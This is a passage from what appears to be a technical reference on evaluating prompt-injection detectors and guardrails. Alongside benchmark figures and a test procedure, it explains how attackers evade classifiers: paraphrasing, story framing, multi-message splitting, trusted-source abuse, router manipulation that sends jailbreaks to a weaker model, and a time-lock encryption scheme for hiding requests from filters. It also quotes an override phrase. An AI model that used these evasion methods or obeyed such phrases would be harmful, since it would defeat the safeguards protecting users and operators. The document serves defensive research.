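| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

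The F1 scores of the first three detectors aren't directly comparable with the rest, because only those three trained on similar prompts. Of the three, DeBERTa is the best on familiar data, where it flags 1.2% of harmless prompts, but it flags nearly a third of the harmless security prompts from public collections.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate can mislead if the operator sets that rate on the wrong harmless prompts. DeBERTa catches 98.4% of attacks with a threshold that flags 1% of the familiar harmless prompts, but this result doesn't measure how often it would flag unfamiliar harmless prompts.

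Shire and Kim suspect that training specifically on injections causes the over-blocking, since the two general safety classifiers flagged fewer harmless prompts overall than the detectors trained for the study. The evidence is mixed. The general classifiers also missed more than half the attacks, so they flag less of everything. ProtectAI, an injection detector, flagged fewer of the public prompts than either general classifier.

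A set of hand-written rules gave the most lopsided result, catching only 3.5% of attacks in the main test but flagging 23% of the harmless security prompts.

### Why moving the threshold doesn't help

Raising the threshold should reduce false alarms, so Shire and Kim tried the whole range from 0 to 1 on their three trained detectors. They looked for a threshold with an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public security prompts. No threshold met both requirements for any detector in any training run. Among thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for TF-IDF and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

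In one run, DeBERTa gave 63% of the harmless security prompts an attack probability of 0.1 or less and 32% a probability of 0.9 or more. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 therefore changes the decision on only about 5% of them. Most of the prompts the detector misclassifies get a probability near 0 or 1, and a threshold high enough to let the high-scoring harmless prompts through also lets real attacks through.

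The usual way of choosing a threshold, maximising F1 on a validation set, was also unstable. For DeBERTa, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across training runs. The results hardly differed, because so few prompts score between those values, but the threshold is therefore a very poor indicator of how readily the detector flags prompts.

Poor calibration doesn't explain these false alarms, though Akinrele and Gowda suspected it caused similar failures. Shire and Kim applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes the probabilities less extreme without changing their order. It halved the calibration error but didn't change the false-positive rate, because harmless prompts that had scored higher than attacks still did.

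An F1 of 0.95 may be stricter than some operators need. When Shire and Kim chose the threshold using the correct labels for the test prompts, DistilBERT caught 79% of attacks with a 5% false-positive rate on all 1,472 harmless prompts. A company that teaches computer security might accept that trade-off. It would need its own labelled security prompts to set the threshold, and its result would probably be worse than Shire and Kim's.

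### What the detectors had learned

Shire and Kim looked up the words with the highest attack weights in the TF-IDF detector. The heaviest are common words such as "and", "the" and "you", which have nothing to do with hostility. A group below them includes "tool" (5.9), "internal" (5.8), "disregard" (5.2), "system" (5.1), "guidelines" (5.0) and "instructions" (4.5). Terms for overriding instructions also appear in 23% of the harmless prompts from public collections, and terms such as "system", "tool" or "context" appear in 39%.

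In one harmless example, a user asks why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky in a legal research tool. The question is almost the same as the security trainer's in Message B, and the detector gave it a 72% probability of being an attack. It gave an 85% probability to a request for help writing a system prompt that *resists* attacks.

The weights explain only the linear model. DeBERTa and DistilBERT may rely on similar associations, but Shire and Kim didn't examine their internal workings. They found that sentence structure matters as well as vocabulary. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that assign a role, set up a fictional scene or order something to be run, compared with 25% of the others.

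The rate also varied by collection, at 37% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18% for OpenAssistant and 5% for Dolly. Of the three, only LMSYS-Chat-1M supplied no harmless prompts for training, even in paraphrase, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the difference.

### Why extra training examples didn't carry over

The obvious remedy is to train the detector on harmless prompts that look like attacks. Shire and Kim added 419 specially written ones and trained the two neural networks again:

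| Harmless security prompts flagged | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially written | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

On the public prompts, DeBERTa didn't improve at all, and DistilBERT's improvement was too uneven across the five runs to be statistically significant. The new examples resembled the specially written test prompts, and the networks seem to have learned that this kind of text is harmless without learning anything general about text that discusses attacks. Testing only on the specially written prompts would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved.

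The false-alarm rate on public prompts stayed about level whether the researchers added 100, 200, 300 or 419 examples of the same kind. They haven't tested training examples taken from public conversations, which would be the natural next step. An operator with its own harmless traffic is better placed than the researchers were, because it can train on the kind of text its users write.

### Wrapped prompts, specialised subjects and disguises

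For another set, Shire and Kim rewrote 333 harmless security prompts and 333 attacks in three ways meant to change their form but not their intent. DeBERTa flagged 72% of the harmless prompts when they were wrapped in JSON, a data format that many tools return. It flagged 80% when unrelated text surrounded them, and 92% when they followed a line that resembled a system instruction.

These prompts were difficult even before the changes, so the figures don't apply to ordinary tool results. The last change also makes the "harmless" label doubtful, because a detector could reasonably flag a prompt that imitates a privileged speaker. The JSON result is harder to excuse, because agents routinely read JSON and DeBERTa-PI flagged every harmless prompt in this set.

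DistilBERT made opposite errors on two specialised subjects. On programming text, the share of attacks it caught fell to 43.5%, while its false-positive rate stayed at 3%. On legal text, it caught 99% of attacks but flagged 25% of harmless passages (with large differences between training runs). Its overall F1 of 0.889 on the four subjects tested doesn't show either problem. TF-IDF also flagged 25% of harmless legal passages, but it caught 92% of attacks in programming text.

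The DeBERTa and DistilBERT detectors caught about 99% of 405 attacks disguised with look-alike characters, digits in place of letters, or invisible characters, and the TF-IDF detector caught 97%. The training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so these results show that the detectors can learn them, but not how they would handle a new one.

The benchmark covers only single messages in English, and its attackers don't adapt to the detector. Its stress sets contain deliberately difficult prompts, so they can't be used directly to estimate everyday false-positive rates. An operator can roughly estimate the everyday rate from the share of traffic that resembles those sets. If 1% of harmless prompts were like the public security prompts and the rest were like the familiar ones, DeBERTa would flag 0.01 × 31.4% + 0.99 × 1.2%, or about 1.5% of them. At a security company where the share was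 20%, it would flag about 7%.

Even the lower figure is too high for most services. Using only the rates on familiar prompts, Shire and Kim calculate that if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, 7% of the prompts DeBERTa flags would be attacks, compared with 4% for DistilBERT.

### Trigger words and a proposed cure

NotInject, the collection of harmless prompts that several earlier studies used, was an early attempt to measure over-blocking in injection detectors. To build it, Li and Liu (2024) compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless prompts in *InjecGuard* and found words much more common in attacks. A language model and three security specialists removed unsuitable words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around the rest. The 339 prompts are split into three equal groups, with one, two or three of these trigger words per prompt. A typical prompt asks whether it's safe to ignore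 a warning in some code.

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

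PIGuard, which Li and Liu first called InjecGuard, is their own detector. They trained it in four steps:

1. They trained a DeBERTa network on about 77,000 attacks and harmless prompts.
2. They gave the trained network every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any that the network flagged revealed a bias.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless prompts that combined the flagged tokens.
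4. They added these prompts to the training data and trained the network again from the beginning.

The fix reduced the share of NotInject prompts flagged from 36% to 13%, and the detector also caught slightly more attacks. Retraining from scratch was important, because continuing to train the existing network reduced the share only to 32%. The method needs few resources and finds biased words that a person might never think of.

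However, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the corrective examples and the NotInject prompts, in the same one-, two- and three-word groups. Shire and Kim's results suggest that extra examples look most effective in this situation. PIGuard's false-positive rate of 14% on other harmless prompts is also more than a hundred times too high for the email assistant in the first example.

PIGuard's later results vary widely between tests. According to WashU, where one of the research groups behind it works, PIGuard came first among the open-source guardrails in a large experiment by Mozilla AI. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), Zhuowen Liu, who wasn't part of the PIGuard team, set every detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts in each test. PIGuard then caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates an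 agent's work with tools.

Liu collected harmless tool results without manual labeling by running AgentDojo's correct sequence of tool calls with no injection and recording the output. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these texts, including a password update confirmation that it scored 1.00. If the application dropped or stopped at every flagged result, 60% of the tasks would fail even without an attacker.

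PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which explains much of the difference. Seeing attacks only as short prompts was less useful. The data contained 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection in that form, but when these attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52% of those it had seen and 56% of those it hadn't. The Horizon-Labs detector, which was trained on agent-style inputs but shares no data with any of these benchmarks, caught 82% of AgentDojo's attacks and flagged none of its harmless results.

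Newer safety models do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 113 prompts with one trigger word and four of the 113 with three (3.5%), while Granite's rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. Longer texts remain a problem. Prompt Guard 2 flagged under 1% of the harmless tool results in Liu's study, but 95% of the harmless inputs in an email-summary test from *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of long documents.

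### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random sample of prompts held out from training. When the prompts come from several datasets, this overstates the classifier's accuracy, because it has trained on other prompts from every dataset in the test. Many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so the classifier can get the label right just by recognising the dataset.

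For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, six with only attacks and five with only harmless prompts. He trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. With the usual random split, their AUROC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when he left out each dataset in turn, trained on the others and tested on the one left out.

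The share of pairs in which the harmless prompt outscores the attack rose about 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, performance fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

Some datasets suffered far more than others:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, other prompts from the dataset in training | Accuracy, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
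| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row matters most for an email assistant. All of these emails are harmless, so every error is a false alarm. The false-positive rate was 0.8% when the classifier had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it hadn't. A company that installs a ready-made detector is in the second situation, because the detector wasn't trained on the company's email.

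The gap remained when Fomin looked only at datasets containing both classes, so single-class datasets don't fully explain it. He also tried seven remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight or removing the activations that best identify a dataset. The most successful improved accuracy by 0.7 points. Some of the features that identify a dataset also identify attacks, so removing them makes attacks harder to detect.

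Testing on held-out datasets can still overestimate how well the classifier performs. If two datasets come from the same authors or use the same templates, holding one out doesn't make it unfamiliar to a classifier trained on the other. The test also doesn't include attackers who adapt to the classifier, so measuring performance against them requires a separate evaluation.

### A test procedure

An operator can put these findings together in the following order.

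1. Write a label policy before labelling anything. It should say what counts as an attack in each channel, with examples of difficult cases, such as a colleague's email asking for the invoices or a newsletter that quotes an injection. Two people should then label a sample separately and discuss their disagreements. Simple questions work best. Shire and Kim's two reviewers nearly always agreed on whether a prompt was harmless, but agreed only 75.5% of the time on whether it was about security.

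2. Keep related examples together. All paraphrases, translations and disguised versions of a prompt belong in the same portion of the data, as do copies that appear in several datasets. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark of guardrails, removes duplicates both within and between datasets. Fomin found that 10.5% of his prompts had an exact copy in another dataset, all of them harmless. For a detector from a supplier, the operator should ask what it trained on and avoid testing it on the same material.

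3. Hold out whole sources. The *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* benchmark keeps nine datasets entirely out of training. For the email assistant, a better test would be the mail of a department, with its employees' permission, that contributed nothing to training. Results for each source should stay separate, because an average could hide a rate like Enron's.

4. Test harmless look-alikes, preferably ones that real people wrote for their own purposes. A good set would include security questions, quoted attacks, order forms, instructions between colleagues and ordinary tool results. Specially written examples are useful for finding mistakes, but they can make a repair look complete when it isn't.

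5. Test each language that users write in. Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes an evaluation set in English and eight machine-translated languages. Translation is a cheap start, though translated text lacks the slang, spelling mistakes and mixed languages of real messages. Each language needs its own false-positive rate, since a rate of 10% in Danish would barely show in an average dominated by English.

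6. Set the threshold on harmless prompts kept for that purpose. To get a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 10,000 harmless emails, the operator sorts them by score and places the threshold so that only the top ten are flagged. The true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, because ten is a small number. The operator then measures recall and false alarms once, on the test sets, without adjusting the threshold again.

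Small test sets can't confirm a low false-alarm rate. If a detector flags none of *n* harmless prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). For NotInject's 339 prompts that is 0.9%, and confirming a rate under 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no false alarms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites a recent classifier with a reported rate of 0.5% on a test of 465 records, which is at most two or three false alarms. The paper also notes that rates this low come from tests that match the training data.

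A language model used as a judge needs retesting whenever its instructions change. When Fomin gave the same model four versions of the instructions, the model's recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%.

7. Run the classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything. The application records what it would have done, and reviewers check the flagged prompts, which gives the precision directly. Recall is much harder to measure. In the example at the start, the classifier misses 50 attacks among about 989,000 unflagged prompts, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 20,000 of them to find one. Planting known attacks in test accounts is more practical. During the trial, the assistant needs some other protection, such as having no permission to send mail, and users should know that reviewers may read some of their messages.

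8. Give people a way to appeal once blocking begins. The notice should say that an automatic check stopped the message, and somebody with the authority to release it should look at the complaint. An attacker can complain too, so an appeal shouldn't release anything automatically. Many people will simply give up or rephrase, which means that complaints undercount false alarms, and reviewers should also check a random sample of blocked prompts. Confirmed mistakes can go into the next round of training, with some kept back for testing. Where the application asks for confirmation instead of blocking, each mistake costs the user less, and the operator can afford a lower threshold.

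## How classifiers are evaded and what defenders can do

An attacker can keep changing a prompt to get it past a classifier, while the prompts in a test set stay the same. Classifiers use features that tend to accompany attacks, so the attacker tries to remove those features without spoiling the attack. The best countermeasure depends on which feature the attacker removes.

### Changing the text but keeping the request

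Word matching misses words whose characters have been altered, although a language model can often still read them. Normalisation reverses the alterations it has rules for, and detectors trained on altered examples did well on PIDS-Bench. But each new kind of alteration needs a new rule or new examples, and normalisation can damage legitimate text.

Rewording an attack defeats a classifier that relies on learned vocabulary, because the new words carry little or no weight. Unlisted synonyms defeated Munirathinam's alignment method in this way. Switching to a language that was rare in the training data has much the same effect. Defenders can use embeddings or neural encoders, which compare meanings, and train them on paraphrases and translations. These methods need more computation and can still flag honest discussions of security. Translating every message into English first is simpler, but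 it adds a delay and another program that can make mistakes.

Attackers can frame a harmful request as a story or a research project so that it looks like ordinary prompts of that kind. Google DeepMind's probe, for example, missed many cyberattack requests written as stories. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* (2026), a talk published by SecWest, describes a classifier that predicts whether a prompt is harmful, what its goal is and what framing disguises that goal. Separating goal from framing should help reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. A novelist's request for a tense scene in a bank has a harmless goal, so the story frame shouldn't count against it, while a request for working malware still has a harmful goal when it is framed as a story.

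The talk's abstract gives no accuracy figures. The extra labels also take work to produce, and people may disagree about them, as they often do about a prompt's purpose. Even a correct goal label may not distinguish a company testing its own network from an attacker probing someone else's, because both may want the same thing from the model. Telling them apart then requires evidence from outside the prompt.

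### Splitting an attack or borrowing a trusted source

A classifier that scores one message at a time can miss a request spread over several, because each part may be harmless by itself. Defenders can instead score the conversation as a whole, as the exchange classifiers that Akinrele and Gowda review do, but this takes more computation. If a conversation has 20 messages of 200 tokens each, checking them separately means reading 4,000 tokens, while rereading the whole conversation after every message means reading 42,000. A classifier that keeps a running summary avoids most of the rereading but may lose the detail that connects two messages.

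With whole-conversation scoring, a strange remark early on can also make a user's later, ordinary questions look suspicious. The method can still miss attacks, since even the best classifier in Google DeepMind's comparison missed some multi-turn ones. And if the parts of an attack arrive in five different emails, the application has to check together everything the assistant reads for one task, whichever conversation it came from.

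Rules based on a prompt's source fail when an attacker can write through a trusted one, such as a company wiki or a colleague's email account. The channel label may be accurate, but it doesn't show who wrote the dangerous sentence. A defender can record the author of each edit where the software allows it, and can screen trusted sources too. Screening them causes more false alarms, since wikis and colleagues' emails are full of legitimate instructions.

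Defenders can also check whether the agent's next action serves the user's request, regardless of what prompted the action. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) criticises existing defences for judging each incoming text by itself instead of ensuring that actions fit the user's task. This check requires access to the user's request and some reasoning about it, so it will usually be slower than a small classifier. It is also harder when the request is vague, because a request like "Deal with my inbox" could justify almost any action.

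### Misleading a router

Attackers can make a router misclassify a query's difficulty, just as they can make a security classifier misclassify its intent. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims. An attacker may want to run up costs by sending easy queries to the expensive model, degrade answers by sending hard queries to the cheap one, or get a harmful request to whichever model is least likely to refuse it.

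They tested four routers that choose between GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model. The threshold was set so that each model normally received half the queries. The researchers then added text designed to push the router one way. These are the results for an attacker who can see the router's scores:

| How the router decides | Maths questions sent to GPT-4o, aim: higher cost | Maths questions sent to Mixtral, aim: worse answers | Jailbreaks sent to Mixtral, aim: no refusal |
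|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuned encoder | 99.3% | 86.9% | 61.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.6% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Similarity to past queries | 94.8% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 92.9% | 50.9% | 47.8% |

Raising a query's apparent difficulty was easier than lowering it, probably because adding any text makes a query look more complex. The cost attack relies on the strong assumption that an attacker can intercept other people's queries and add text to them. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a more ordinary attacker, a paying customer who wants the best model's answers at the small model's price.

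The most worrying result is that attackers can make a jailbreak more likely to work by changing which model answers it. Mixtral complied with 76% of the jailbreaks in the test and GPT-4o with about 10%, so success depended largely on the route. With the matrix-factorisation router, rerouting raised the share of successful jailbreaks from 43% to 73%. The best protection is to screen every prompt to the same standard whichever model will answer it, so that attackers gain nothing by changing the route. This reduces the savings from routing, because the operator must also pay for screening on the cheap route.

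Elbakoury and colleagues recommend routing prompts by information the application controls, such as the task type declared by the calling program and the customer's account tier. Users then can't choose a route by asking for it in their message. But an easy tax question and a hard one can have the same declared task type, so the router will send some easy questions to the expensive model and some hard ones to the cheap model.

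RerouteGuard, a defence proposed by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, looks for the added text. A small neural network compares each new query with four ordinary ones and labels each pair as the same kind or different. If it labels more than half the pairs "different", RerouteGuard blocks the query. This takes about 9 milliseconds. On the fixed tests, no manipulated query got through to the wrong model, and the false-positive rate averaged under 2.5%. The rate was about 4% on difficult but legitimate queries, which most need the expensive model.

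That perfect result came from tests on attacks made by the same three methods that produced the training examples. When the researchers let an attacker with full access to the router also adapt to RerouteGuard, 26% to 32% of attempts succeeded. An attacker who saw only scores still failed every time. Simpler defences did worse even on the fixed tests. A perplexity filter stopped most of the gibberish additions but none of the fluent ones. Letting the four routers vote barely helped, because text that fooled one often fooled the others.

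An operator can send queries that RerouteGuard flags to a default model instead of blocking them, as long as that model has full safeguards. A false alarm would then do much less harm.

Some systems route requests among agents instead of models, and may choose an agent by reading the description its maker wrote. A dishonest maker can write a flattering one. *Linguistic Firewall* (2026) tests a router called ANTAP that relies on measurements of each agent's behaviour. Three added tokens raised the attack success rate against a comparison router from 64% to over 86%, while the rate against ANTAP stayed between 55% and 63% however many tokens the attacker used. Routing on behaviour therefore limits what an attacker gains by adding text, but more than half the attacks still worked, and somebody has to measure each agent before the router can use it.

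### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

*RAISED* distinguishes static attacks from adaptive ones. A static attack is chosen without reference to the defended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker queries that model repeatedly and uses its responses to improve the injected text.

Static tests overstate protection because attackers repeat what works instead of sending attacks in the proportions found in a benchmark. A defence may stop 95% of the attacks in a benchmark because it handles the styles its developers knew about, but attackers can use the other 5% to decide what to try next.

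*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks against each defence on AgentDojo. With Qwen3-4B as the agent's model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points. Some defences that let through few static attacks, including PIGuard, let through up to half of the adaptive ones. The paper proposes a rival defence, so its researchers had a reason to show the others at their worst, but across the field, defences that look strong against fixed attacks tend to do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

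A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence is safe. *RAISED* tested its own defence with an automated attacker, which failed because it never received a signal showing which of its attempts came closer to succeeding. The paper rightly doesn't report this as robustness, since a more patient attacker, or one with a better starting point, might have found such a signal.

### A detector trained against its attacker

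Defenders can prepare for adaptive attacks by including them in training. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds on an existing technique called known-answer detection. A language model receives an instruction to repeat a secret string, followed by the text to be checked. The text passes if the model repeats the string; otherwise, the text probably contained an instruction that interfered with the first one.

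DataSentinel makes this detection model *easier* to distract, so that it reacts to injections a normal model might resist. Training alternates between two steps, and three rounds were enough. In the first step, a program searches for an injection that would mislead the main model without distracting the detector. The second step trains the detector to catch that injection.

In the toughest test, the attacker knew everything except the secret string. The injected task was always sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), while the application's own task varied. These are the shares of attacks that each detector missed:

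| Detector | Six other application tasks | Application also does sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection, no extra training | 18–53% | 93% |
| Trained, but not against adapting attacks | 16–43% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | 0–6% | 87% |

Training against an adapting attacker clearly helped in the middle column, but it stops working in the last, where the application already performs the task the attacker wants done. The attacker then needs no instruction, only misleading data, such as a hostile review worded so that the model classifies it as positive. DataSentinel detects instructions, so it has nothing to detect in this attack.

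The detector raised one false alarm in 700 clean texts, but these were short items such as headlines and text messages. Liu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag legitimate instructions, which would be a serious problem in a mailbox full of them. They suggest giving the detector more context, such as the chat history. Each check took about 1.6 seconds on their hardware, or 0.7 with a smaller detection model, compared with 15.3 seconds for the main model's work. They designed the adaptive attacks themselves and leave stronger ones to future work, so the 0–6% result may not hold against other attackers.

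### LLMail-Inject

A public contest avoids some of this problem because the attackers have no stake in the defence. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the organisers' paper on one such contest, describes a setting very close to the email assistant in this reference. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it call a tool without its user's permission. They could see the result of an attempt and try again.

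The organisers used Prompt Shields, Spotlighting, a language model as judge, TaskTracker, and a fifth defence that combined these four. TaskTracker looks for signs in a model's activations that its task has changed. Participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases. The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase but caution that the phases are not a controlled comparison, so a lower success rate in the second wouldn't by itself prove that the changes worked.

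Attackers' success can be counted per submission or per team, and the two rates can differ widely. As a hypothetical example, suppose a defence stops 99.5% of a team's emails and each email is an independent attempt. A team that sends 300 emails then has a 78% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, which improves their chances further. An operator whose assistant could leak confidential documents should care about the per-team rate.

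Researchers have since tested other detectors on the published emails, which makes the emails static attacks again. Munirathinam's hand-written rules caught nearly all of the emails he tested, but their writers were trying to get past Microsoft's defences and had never seen his rules. Wu and Maslowski also used the collection, and they state that they tested neither adaptive attacks nor attacks spread over several messages.

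### A theoretical limit on filters

Better training might seem able to close every gap eventually. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models it can't, given certain assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model it protects.
- Its developers can send the model prompts and study the replies, but the filter can't use the model's internals when it checks a prompt.
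- Innocent prompts are very varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them pass. (Otherwise it could block everything.)
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, and extra computers don't speed up the solution. The standard example multiplies two secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*. The solver starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n* at each step. The answer is

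*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut by reducing the exponent 2^*t* to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, then *n* = 77. The slow way, squaring repeatedly modulo 77, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. For the shortcut, (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, and 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so 2^4 = 16 gives the same answer with far less work. Anyone can factor 77, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two sufficiently large primes. The puzzle maker can make the slow way take as long as they like by choosing *t*.

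In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request using the solution to a puzzle as the key. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the result looks like random digits. Text generators use random digits to choose among likely next words, so the attacker uses these digits to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

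Some models can't be fully protected by any fast outside filter, but the proof doesn't show that today's assistants are among them. The model in the proof searches its input for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds, and Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour may be contrived. They reply that odd-looking theoretical weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from smart contracts on Ethereum. That is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence about any particular chatbot. The theorem also doesn't establish how often filters fail, so a filter within its scope could still catch nearly every attack that people actually send.

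If a small filter is less capable than the main model, an attacker can evade it without cryptography by writing the prompt in a language or encoding that the main model understands but the filter doesn't.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem for stronger filters, which can run for any amount of time too short to break encryption. In those versions, the attacker either shares a secret key with the model or uses the model's public key, so the model must be set up from the start to work with the attacker. This is a reasonable worry if the model comes from an untrusted supplier, but it is unlikely to affect most operators.

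Defenders can use a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted model, since the filter could do its work with similar compute. An operator who trusts the model but not the prompts can use the same model for both jobs, perhaps doubling the compute needed to read each prompt. If the operator can read the model's internals, another option is to use probes on its activations. The theorem doesn't cover these probes because it is about filters without access to the internals.

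Output checks are harder to assess. Some harmful outputs are easy to recognise, such as an email addressed to someone outside the company, and nothing in the paper rules out a program that catches them. But for outputs whose harm is difficult to judge, Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit that applies even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

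Neither theorem applies to limits on permissions, because these limits don't depend on recognising anything. An assistant that can't send mail can't forward the invoices, however well the attacker has hidden the request. But the limits also make the assistant less useful. Wu and Maslowski mention designs such as CaMeL, which keep a model that reads outside text away from sensitive data, and note that this restricts what the application can do. Limiting permissions also doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with a misleading summary or instructions for making a weapon.

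### Keeping a classifier current

Attackers soon find ways past any classifier, so defenders have to keep looking for its failures. Bolloju's talk describes a cycle for doing this. A new team has almost no real attacks to train on, so it begins with synthetic ones that cover every combination of goal and framing, and an automated judge checks the labels. Once the classifier is live, automated agents attack it continuously. The team adds the failures it has verified to the next round of training, along with legitimate prompts that the classifier wrongly blocked.

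Retraining requires both missed attacks and harmless prompts, because a classifier retrained only on missed attacks will raise more false alarms. Verification is the bottleneck, since automated attackers produce findings faster than people can read them. If they report 5,000 supposed failures a week and each takes a minute to check, that is about 83 hours of work. A language model can do the first sorting, but its mistakes will end up in the training data unless people check a sample.

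The testing needs authorisation from the system's owner. It should use accounts with invented data and tools that can't reach external systems, because a successful injection on a real mailbox could, for example, forward someone's invoices.

In Bolloju's scheme, a new version goes live only if recall holds and false positives stay within a set budget. Suppose the present classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.10%, and the budget is 0.12%. A candidate with 94% and 0.15% would not go live, even though it catches more attacks. On a test of 500 attacks, a recall of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop to 89% may be due to chance. The operator must also keep some failures out of training, because PIDS-Bench showed that a detector can thoroughly learn one style of example without improving on others, and attacks from the same automated agents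 may share a style.

Attackers can also exploit retraining on live traffic. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that someone who can send many queries and influence how the system labels them may be able to bias the next version of a router. The same could happen to a security classifier that treats every complaint about a blocked prompt as a confirmed false alarm. The main protection is to verify labels before training on them. Limiting how many training examples can come from one account also helps, but both measures delay fixes.

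An adaptive attacker needs feedback, which a defender can restrict. The service can return a plain refusal instead of a numerical score and limit how many flagged prompts an account may send. With a limit of 20 a day, an attack that takes 1,000 attempts would take 50 days from one account but only one day from 50 accounts, so such limits work best where accounts are hard to get. Neither measure protects a detector whose weights are public, because an attacker can run a copy and practise without limit. Both measures also inconvenience honest users. A plain refusal gives someone with a legitimate question little idea of what to change, and a security trainer preparing a course could use up the day's allowance in a morning.
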